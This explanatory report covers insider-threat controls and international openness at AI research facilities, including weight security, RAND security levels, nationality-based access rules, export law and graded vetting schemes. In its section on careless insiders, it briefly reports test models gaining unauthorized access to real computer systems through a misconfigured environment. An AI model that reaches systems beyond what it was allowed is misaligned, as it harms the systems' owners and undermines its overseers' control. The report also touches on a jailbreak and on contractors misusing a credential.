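# International Scientific Openness and Insider Threat Controls at AI Research Facilities

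## What an AI research facility protects and who works there

AI research facilities are where people train the most capable AI models or test what those models can do. They include the offices and computing clusters of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. International scientific openness at these facilities means recruiting across borders, admitting foreign visitors and collaborators, and publishing results. Insiders are people with authorized access to a facility, its systems or its knowledge. Insider threat controls are the facility's measures against harm by these people, including vetting, access limits, monitoring and rules on conduct.

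Openness and control conflict because the people who build the strongest models come from many countries, and one of them could take what they build. If a facility turns away everyone a security officer might worry about, it loses researchers it cannot easily replace. But admitting everyone on equal terms means trusting that none of them works for a foreign intelligence service or ever will.

The companies have begun to act on that worry. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring the company's own staff. Some companies now divide their offices by access level. An OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to hiding a recording device in a conference room.

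### Weights, insights and evaluations

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is very expensive, but the finished model is in effect a very large file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND singled out weights as the asset to guard because they combine the computing power, training data and improvements in method that make a strong model hard to build. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the expense and work of training. Running a stolen copy takes computing power, which RAND then priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word-pieces), and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training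 starts. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Few people need the weights file for their daily work. Most staff, including researchers, use a model by sending it text and reading its output, and RAND noted that most uses do not require free access to the full weights. The people who do need the file run the clusters that store and serve the model, or work directly on the training run. Even this group can be made smaller. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

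An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the earlier RAND framework to these insights and found no single object to secure, because they are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Some can be conveyed in a few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a brief conversation. The team counted 44 ways an attacker could obtain them.

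Nearly everyone who does research at a facility needs some of these insights, and many need a lot of them. RAND made the same point in 2024 about architecture, which both researchers looking for improvements and engineers tuning efficiency have to know. Architecture is also small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building, whereas the weights run to terabytes, so a monitoring system could at least detect a copy in transit.

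Stolen weights give the thief a single model that will become outdated, whereas a researcher who leaves with insights can help build the next model if the new employer has the computing power and data to use those insights. A large company or a state-backed laboratory would have both, but a criminal gang probably would not and would much rather have the weights.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as building weapons or attacking computer networks. The test works badly if the model refuses to answer. Anthropic's released models have automatic filters, called classifiers, that block things like malware development, so the company gives outside cyber evaluators versions with reduced safeguards, which the public cannot get. The test materials and results are also sensitive, because a record of where a model gave real help toward a weapon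 would show a malicious reader which questions to ask.

Few people have the specialized skills to run these evaluations, and many of those who do work outside the facility, at government institutes or nonprofit evaluators such as METR. They need an interface to the model and permission to ask it questions that nobody else may ask, but they don't need the weight files or the training methods.

### Recruiting, visiting and publishing

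A facility's openness in hiring can vary separately from its openness in publishing, though people who argue about openness often treat it as a single quantity. A facility can recruit from sixty countries and publish nothing about how it trains its models, or publish freely while hiring only citizens.

A recruited researcher works inside the facility for years and learns its insights in the ordinary course of work, including from failed experiments that are never published. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argued that US laboratories can keep hiring the world's best researchers if they vet staff according to risk. Much of the dispute over openness is about whether that is true.

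Visitors include academic guests, research partners, outside evaluators and contractors. Their access is shorter and easier to limit than a recruit's, because the host can decide in advance what they will see. But some are people the host did not choose and does not supervise. After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices including running tests in an isolated computing environment with no internet access by default.

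Publishing shares a facility's results with everyone, including rivals, without giving anyone access to the facility. Developers can also publish model weights, and RAND observed that once they have done so, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of the model. The less a facility publishes, the more its staff know that outsiders do not, and the more a foreign intelligence service would gain by recruiting one of them.

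### How international the workforce is

MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the best-known count. It covered researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and used the country of each researcher's undergraduate degree as a stand-in for origin. Among those working at US institutions, 38 percent had a Chinese undergraduate degree and 37 percent an American one. A July 2023 estimate attributed to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the foreign-born or foreign-educated share of leading US-based AI researchers at about 70 percent.

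Both figures are several years old, and neither measures citizenship. A researcher with a bachelor's degree from Beijing may now be a US citizen, and CSET's "foreign-born or foreign-educated" category includes Canadians, naturalized Americans and US natives who studied abroad. Conference authors also differ from company staff, since they include professors and students and exclude most of the engineers who run computing clusters. The figures are enough to conclude that a rule against foreign researchers would affect a very large part of the field in the United States, but not to estimate how many people a particular company would lose.

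### Planted, recruited, self-motivated and careless insiders

Insiders do harm for different reasons, and a measure that works against one sort may do nothing about another.

A planted insider takes the job in order to steal. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its November 2026 share listing that it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. This warning deserves more weight than most in such filings, where companies list even remote risks, because it describes something that had already happened.

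A recruited or coerced insider joins honestly and changes later, for money, out of conviction, or because somebody threatens a relative. Anthropic also warned in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A background check at hiring cannot identify this person because the recruitment or coercion has not happened yet.

A self-motivated insider acts without a sponsor, and the motive may be a grudge, curiosity or a plan to start a company. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labeling vendors, firms whose workers grade and annotate model output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. They had access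 to one of these, Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took model weights, and Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. The contractors appear to have acted for themselves. They were not employees, so a facility's insiders can include people who are not on its payroll.

A careless insider means no harm. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Somebody had misconfigured the test environment at an outside evaluator and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models' own conduct, but the open connection was a human mistake that vetting for loyalty would not have caught.

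### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of how well a facility guards its weights is the scale RAND published in 2024. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker the defenses should stop.

| Level | Attacker the facility should be able to stop | RAND's rough picture of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
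| SL2 | Professionals after an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state cyber services | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

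RAND says a facility at any of the first four levels can likely stop the attacker, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this.

The word "insiders" in the SL3 row covers a disgruntled employee or one bribed by a criminal group. An employee planted or coerced by a state's intelligence service has that service's money, technical help and patience behind them, so the operation belongs at SL4 or SL5. A facility could therefore meet SL3 in full and still have no good defense against a well-run foreign agent on its staff.

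The levels are also based on expert judgment, not measurement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and scored which attackers could carry out which attacks by roughly averaging their opinions. Only two of the 32 were experts on insider threats, so the scale is probably more reliable for hacking than for insiders. For know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a parallel set of five insight security levels and left each organization to decide which insights deserve protection.

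On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that two people familiar with the matter placed the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who served on the US National Security Council and has since examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level, and that it falls well below what defending against China would require. The Israeli news site ynet explained in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) that the worry is more about theft of the models than leaks of users' conversations or personal details.

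Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterization of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the method, but it weakens the conclusion less, because Anthropic had conceded much the same thing in August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which goes through the relevant appendix, the company claims protection against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques outside the scope of its defenses, and adds that no developer of frontier models currently meets the higher standard. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner, since it consists of the newspaper's unnamed sources and Rosen's judgment.

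Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, because stealing a model's weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes the legitimate ways of extracting the model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly. The standard it recommends for the industry is higher than its own. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, Anthropic recommends that AI developers protect themselves against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4.

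### An invented facility and three of its people

Arguments about who should be admitted tend to go wrong when "foreign researchers" and "insiders" stay abstract, so this section uses a hypothetical facility in the United States with 1,000 staff. It trains models close to the strongest in existence and protects their weights at about SL3. Of the staff, 400 know some unpublished training method. Dangerous capability evaluations involve 25 people, including visitors, and 15 administrators can reach the files that hold the weights. The numbers are made up, but the proportions follow from what each job requires.

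Researcher A is a Chinese citizen on a US work visa who designs training methods. A knows as much as anyone about why the facility's models are better than its competitors'. A doesn't need to copy the model weights and isn't allowed to. If A passed something on, it would probably be in conversation, which would leave no record on a server.

Visitor B is a British government scientist who runs dangerous capability evaluations. B spends a few weeks at a time on site, works with a version of the model whose safeguards the facility has reduced, and leaves with results that the British government will read. B's employer is a close ally of the United States and has vetted B under its own rules. The facility did not choose B and cannot dismiss B.

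Engineer C, who was born in the US, administers the servers that hold the model's weights. C could not explain how the training methods work and has never sat in on an evaluation. But C is one of the 15 people who could copy the whole model, and one of the few who might know how to do it without setting off an alarm.

As far as the facility knows, none of the three is a spy, and it will have to decide what each of them may access without knowing more than that.

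## The case for limiting access to cleared citizens

The strictest way to decide about A, B and C is to give sensitive access only to citizens with a security clearance, which is a government's decision, after an investigation, to trust a person with classified information. The best-known supporters of this rule tend to want only one of its two requirements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for clearances, while the US senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee argue for shutting out citizens of particular countries. The case is strongest when it combines arguments from both sides, and it then has four premises.

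### The four premises

A company can cancel a leaked password, but it cannot recover model weights once they have been copied to a foreign data center, where their new owner can make more copies. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because a country far behind could use it to catch up. He thinks a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to make such systems safe and a lead of a month or two would not, so a theft does harm even if the thief only catches up. The argument is weaker for an ordinary model that will soon be outdated, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China.

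A state can also coerce its citizens abroad. In a June 23, 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Senators Cotton and Lee cited China's National Intelligence Law, which they read as obliging every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to help the intelligence services on demand (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). The 2017 law does require citizens to support state intelligence work, though its clause on their duties doesn't mention people living abroad. Pressure on relatives probably matters more than the statute, because a Chinese court can't reach a researcher in California but a local official can visit the researcher's parents and threaten their pension. According to the news site LatestLY, senators who wrote to Wright in January also pointed to intimidation overseas, and Freedom House, an American democracy organization, ranks China among the governments that practice it most aggressively.

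I think this is the best argument the view has, because it accuses nobody of disloyalty.

A researcher who admires the United States and has no wish to spy may still give in if a foreign official threatens a parent. Loyalty screening would correctly find this person loyal but miss the risk of coercion.

Investigators can vet an American by calling former employers, reading court files and talking to neighbors, but in China they get only what the authorities choose to release. Eleven Republican senators made this point to Wright in a January 2026 letter, which Senator Tom Cotton's office published as *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026). They wrote that vetting would probably miss ties to the Communist Party because China conceals them, and that the Energy Department's counterintelligence office could not keep up with the number of applicants. Congress could fix the backlog with more money,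 but that would not give investigators access to records in China.

The last premise is that a wrong admission does far more harm than a wrong refusal. Let V be what a facility gains by hiring this researcher over the next-best candidate, L the loss if the researcher passes on something decisive, and p the probability of that happening. Hiring is worthwhile only if the expected loss, pL, is smaller than V, so p must be below V/L. If V is $20 million and L is $20 billion, the facility should refuse anyone whose risk exceeds one in a thousand, and an investigator who can't read a candidate's records can't show that the risk is lower than that. Small risks also add up. If 150 of the 400 people who know training methods at the invented facility each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14 percent in the first year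 and better than even over five.

This calculation leaves out the risk from the person hired instead. If that risk is q, refusing the first candidate saves only (p − q)L. With p at 10 in 10,000 and q at 8 in 10,000, the facility gives up $20 million to save $4 million. The argument therefore works only if foreigners pose a much greater risk than citizens, and whether nationality predicts spying that well is a historical question. The argument also depends on rivals having no other way to get the secret, because L shrinks if they do.

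### Aschenbrenner's clearances

Aschenbrenner's "Lock Down the Labs" proposes treating AI companies much as the United States treats nuclear weapons work. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded as heavily as a secure military base. Researchers would need clearances, work in rooms built for classified information, take regular integrity tests, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to quit. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency would keep trying to break in to test security. Aschenbrenner thinks this is possible only with government help, partly because a company can't threaten its staff with prison for leaking.

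He expects the strictest rules to apply to few people. Thousands had access to the most important secrets when he wrote, but he guessed that only dozens at any one company needed the working details of a given breakthrough. He argues that no company will accept a 10 percent slowdown alone, because it would fall behind its competitors, but that the country does better at 90 percent speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. This comparison favors his side because it assumes that the United States would keep no lead without the controls.

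His plan would exclude most of the companies' foreign researchers if the government applied its existing rules to the companies, because US agencies grant clearances only to citizens, apart from rare limited authorizations. He doesn't ask for a limit by nationality in the chapter, but he also doesn't defend this result or propose a different kind of clearance to avoid it.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example also counts against a citizenship rule. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the same measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive mistake. Szilard came from Hungary and Fermi from Italy, and neither was a US citizen at the time.

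### The senators and the GATE Act

Cotton and Lee focus on nationality at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories. In the January letter, the eleven senators tied the issue to AI through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the laboratories in the race with China. They said about 3,200 Chinese nationals had approved access in fiscal 2024 and asked Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all laboratory sites, information and technology.

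The June letter includes newer data from the department. In fiscal 2025, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories and held about 1,300 long research assignments and about 2,100 jobs there. Cotton and Lee added that Chinese nationals had used the laboratories' user facilities, which are shared research installations open to outside scientists, more than 5,000 times. That figure counts uses, including remote ones, so one scientist logging in repeatedly could account for many of them.

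All these numbers measure exposure, and neither letter describes a theft by any of the people it counts. Cotton and Lee also asked Wright how many Chinese nationals, if any, could reach export-controlled technology, so they were calling for an end to the access before they knew how much of it was sensitive.

The House bill *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), known as the GATE Act, would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the national laboratories, including those who already have approval. The energy secretary could waive the ban for an individual after consulting the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI counterintelligence official. The secretary would have to certify that the benefits outweighed the risks and explain the waiver to six congressional committees within 30 days. The bill does not cover private companies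 such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The House bill led by Representative Pat Harrigan would affect a minority of the laboratories' foreign guests. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) quoted a Senate Intelligence Committee count of roughly 40,000 foreign citizens with access in fiscal 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. Harrigan told the outlet that the bill preserved access when counterintelligence professionals judged it to be in the national interest.

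Neither version has got past committee. Cotton introduced the Senate bill on March 11, 2025, and it went to the energy committee. In the press release *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), Lee's office blamed the committee's Democrats for blocking it, although Lee is its chairman. Harrigan's bill went to the House science committee on August 13, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. A related measure may have better prospects because it is part of the intelligence authorization bill, which Congress passes in most years. ExecutiveGov reported that the House Intelligence Committee approved a version in July that would cut off intelligence funding to national laboratories unless they restrict nationals of designated countries of concern.

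### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing its AI model Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, expressly including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026).

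The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control statute as the most likely legal basis. The statute lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never used one to cover every foreign national in the world, and no export control had applied to the two models before.

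Anthropic understood the reason for the directive to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and said other companies' models could do the same. It still complied, switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, because, as Paganini explained, it couldn't reliably tell foreign nationals from other users in real time.

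On June 30, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). Commerce lifted them after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Nationality was a poor test for this danger because a jailbreak works the same whoever uses it. The category was also so broad that it put Canadians and Iranians in the same group and covered British staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warned that the cutoff showed allies they could lose a leading model overnight and would push them to build their own.

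Supporters of a citizenship rule can fairly answer that the order did not test their proposal, because it mostly affected customers, whom a company may know only by an email address and a payment card. An employer knows much more about its staff, because US law requires it to check each new hire's right to work. The hypothetical facility could apply a nationality rule to its 1,000 employees without switching anything off.

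### Whether basic security should come first

Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objected in June 2026 that basic security should come before restrictions on foreigners. As the calculation above shows, refusing to hire A protects very little if an intelligence service can already read the company's internal messages from abroad. In 2024, Aschenbrenner complained that the companies had hackable cloud services, researchers who discussed work at parties and secrets visible through office windows. A company that employed only citizens could have all of these problems.

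In his essay, Aschenbrenner separates ordinary security fixes, which companies could copy from secretive hedge funds, from defenses against a state's full effort, which need new hardware and years of preparation. A company that finished the ordinary fixes before starting on the rest could run out of time. An intelligence service that finds the network harder to break into also has more reason to recruit somebody inside.

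This reply works for clearances and monitoring, which take a long time to set up. It is much weaker for a nationality ban, which needs so little preparation that Commerce imposed one in an evening.

### A, B and C under the rules

The table applies the different rules to the three people at the invented facility, treating it as if the GATE Act covered private companies.

| Rule | A, Chinese citizen on a work visa | A with a green card | B, British evaluator | C, US-born administrator |
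|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared citizens only | Out | Out | Out | In, once cleared |
| GATE Act (House text) | Out without a waiver | In | In | In |
| June 12 order | Out | Probably in | Out | In |

The premise about irreversible theft applies to C, who can reach the weights, more than to anyone else in the table. A rule based only on nationality does nothing about C, but the clearance requirement does, because C would have to be investigated. The full rule treats B worst relative to the risk, since it excludes B despite a vetted job with a close ally and no access to the weight files.

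The green card column is harder to explain on this view. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so A stops being one on the day A's green card arrives. The House version of the GATE Act has the same exemption. Yet A is still a Chinese citizen, A's parents still live where officials can visit them, and A's records are no easier to check.

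A supporter could count the green card as some evidence in A's favor, since it usually takes years to get, involves government background checks and suggests that A plans to stay. But those checks are limited by the same closed files in China, and wanting to stay in California doesn't protect parents in Wuhan. RAND also describes the strongest attackers as having years to work with, which is long enough for an agent to wait for a green card.

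The January letter is more consistent than the bill on this point. The eleven senators complained that the count of 3,200 left out permanent residents, and The Washington Times (2026) understood them to be urging that resident aliens be removed too. Private companies could not easily adopt that policy on their own, because US law generally forbids employers from rejecting green card holders for lacking citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

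Extending the ban to permanent residents would only postpone the problem until they naturalize. China doesn't recognize dual nationality, so a Chinese researcher who became American would no longer be subject to its intelligence law as a citizen, but any parents in Wuhan would still be there. A supporter of the ban who takes coercion seriously therefore has to ask everyone about relatives abroad, whatever passport they hold, including a researcher whose husband's parents live in Moscow.

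## The case for grading access by role and individual risk

If a facility already asks everyone about relatives abroad, a rule about passports adds little. The facility can assess what each job would let a person take and how likely that particular person is to take it. Supporters of graded access want those two assessments to determine how closely the facility checks and watches each member of staff. They would keep A, B and C, and spend most of their effort on C.

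The reason follows from the arithmetic of the cleared-citizens argument, in which a hire is worthwhile if the chance of a decisive leak is below V/L, where V is the researcher's added value and L is the loss from the leak. That argument used a single L for the whole facility, but the loss depends on the job. Suppose A is worth $20 million more than the next-best candidate and could leak methods worth $2 billion to a rival. The facility can then accept A at any risk below one in 100. Administrators are easier to replace, so suppose C is worth only $1 million more than the next candidate but could leak a copy of the model, which would cost the facility $20 billion. The facility should then refuse C at any risk above one in 20,000. No background check can show that a risk is that low, so the facility also has to limit what C can do alone.

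### The Corson report

The idea of guarding a few things strictly and leaving the rest open is much older than AI companies. In 1982, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons, and the Defense Department helped pay for a study by a 19-member panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. One member had run the National Security Agency, and the panel received secret intelligence briefings. The panel published its findings in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually known as the Corson report.

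The panel found a serious leak of technology to the Soviet Union, but nobody showed it a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. Equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade mattered more. It recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by making discoveries faster and accepting that some of them would reach the other side. It wanted no restrictions at all on university research unless the technology met four conditions together:

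- The field moves fast, and basic science turns into applications quickly.
- The technology has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

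The panel considered research a candidate for classification if it would demonstrably lead to military products soon. It also saw a small gray area, such as parts of microelectronics, between that research and open research, and there it allowed two lighter limits. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from particular projects it funded, and it could have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript but could not veto publication. The panel therefore graded access by subject, and within the gray area it accepted a rule based on nationality.

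The four conditions were written for universities, but they are also useful for sorting a company's secrets. An unpublished training method easily meets the first two, and the third is debatable. The fourth rules out the most, because a technique that Chinese developers already know fails it. A facility that applied the test honestly would guard less than all its unpublished work, and it would stop guarding items as rivals rediscovered them.

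The panel assumed that practical know-how rarely passes in a brief conversation, so it worried about a suspect visitor's long immersion in a project rather than a casual look around. That assumption fits AI less well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some AI insights can be passed on in a brief conversation, so a short visit by someone like B carries more risk than a short visit to a chip laboratory did in 1982.

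### NSDD-189 and its limits

The Reagan administration dropped the gray area in September 1985, when the White House issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as NSDD-189. The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. Agencies decide on classification before they award a grant, and they review their grants periodically. They may not restrict unclassified work in other ways unless a statute provides for it. Rice (2001), then national security adviser, confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* that the policy would stay in effect while the new administration reviewed its export controls.

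The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research. Most of what AI companies do therefore falls outside the definition. Stanford advises its researchers that the directive lets them share fundamental research with foreign colleagues without restriction, but that research with limits on publication or foreign access does not qualify. A company that stops publishing its training methods gives up its best legal argument for letting foreign staff work on them freely.

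### How export law treats a foreign colleague

Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign researchers under export controls for decades. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. This rule would no longer apply to A if A had a green card. A company has to establish whether the technology is on a control list, whether the recipient is a foreign person, and whether an export to the recipient's country would need a license. If it would, and no exception applies, the company must obtain the license before showing the person the technology.

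In most industries the controlled technology is a drawing, a file or a machine. Khawam and Schnabel argue that an AI model's answers can also be controlled technology, even if the model itself is not. An evaluator who tests whether an unreleased model will help with a chemical weapon may receive controlled information that nobody had written down before. B's job is to read such answers, so B may raise more deemed-export questions than A.

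Companies comply with the rule through a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in the plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Other companies log who opened which file, but AI models generate information on request, so Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the information security element by having AI companies log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses. The logs discourage misuse and give the company a record if it has to disclose a violation.

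The legal duty covers only controlled technology, however. A cheaper way to train models may be worth billions of dollars without appearing on any control list. To cover such a method, a facility has to extend its plan voluntarily.

Weapons and the technical data about them fall under the State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Even there, section 126.18 provides that nationality alone does not bar someone from defense articles. The section covers foreign companies that receive American defense technology and employ people of several nationalities. Such a company may share the technology with these employees if they hold a clearance from the company's own government, or if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions, including China. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their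 agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The department presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk of passing the technology on. An American AI laboratory couldn't rely on section 126.18 for its own staff, but Khawam and Schnabel recommend the section's screening as a model.

Chinese nationals remain the hard case under both sets of rules. The EAR exempt some releases to citizens of partner countries from licensing, but not releases to Chinese citizens. The company must apply separately for each Chinese employee, submit a résumé, and keep the person away from the controlled work while officials review the application. Under the ITAR, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A company can't always predict whether a model's next answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR, so Khawam and Schnabel conclude that laboratories may have to exclude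 some employees from work designed to draw weapons-related answers out of a model. They would let these employees keep their general access to models. A would lose little, because A designs training methods and doesn't work on weapons evaluations.

### Three depths of vetting

Khawam and Schnabel match the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access would allow. The US government does the same with its own staff. According to its *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, an agency chooses the level of vetting for a position partly by how much damage someone in it could do.

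Most employees would need only a check of their citizenship or immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. For those who query unreleased models or run evaluations on weapons or cyberattacks, the company would also review their substantive contacts. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the deepest vetting. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the company would judge them by guidelines adapted from those for government clearances, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

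The middle group would probably be larger than Khawam and Schnabel suggest. AI researchers use unreleased models in their daily work, so at the invented facility this group could include all 400 people who know an unpublished training method, and many engineers. The proposal also puts A in the middle group only because A uses unreleased models. It doesn't treat knowledge of training methods as a reason for deeper vetting, although that knowledge is the most valuable thing A could pass on.

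### The offer in NSPM-11

The Trump administration was considering both approaches in the same month. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that officials had suggested barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, and that companies' objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. On June 5, 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which leans toward graded vetting.

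The memorandum gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defenses together, securing data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting". The 120 days ran out on October 3. The memorandum required the agencies to pursue partnerships, but it didn't require vetting or set aside money for it.

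Government help could matter a great deal, because an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is interested in a candidate when no employer could. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation on access, which would also reduce conflicts with state privacy law. They don't discuss the drawbacks, which are that the company would act on a judgment it couldn't examine and that A might lose access without learning why.

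Security specialists agree that the field needs better vetting but rank other needs higher. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. It lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI access as a priority, but not among the ten areas that scored highest for importance.

### Five sensitivity levels

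The SL5 Task Force has worked out a graded scheme in more detail. The nonprofit, whose contributors include security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists, wants companies to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. In March it published a preliminary draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Organizations that follow it give every position a sensitivity level based on what the job lets a person reach, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. They review the level every year and whenever the duties change significantly.

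| Level | What the draft adds at this level |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

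Everyone fills in the disclosure form, a "Private SF-86" modeled on the government's security clearance questionnaire. The organization can check the answers only against sources that are lawfully open to a private employer. It rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when they move to a more sensitive job or monitoring produces a warning. This places a heavier burden on people in the least sensitive jobs than Khawam and Schnabel propose, because even a payroll clerk would have to fill in the clearance-style form.

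The draft's strongest protection against an insider like C doesn't depend on vetting. The draft puts every access point to the protected network inside Red Zones, hardened areas modeled on the rooms where governments handle their most secret intelligence. Only people at SenL-5 may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations, and at least one must be a custodian for operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues justify the two-person approval partly on the grounds that private vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries.

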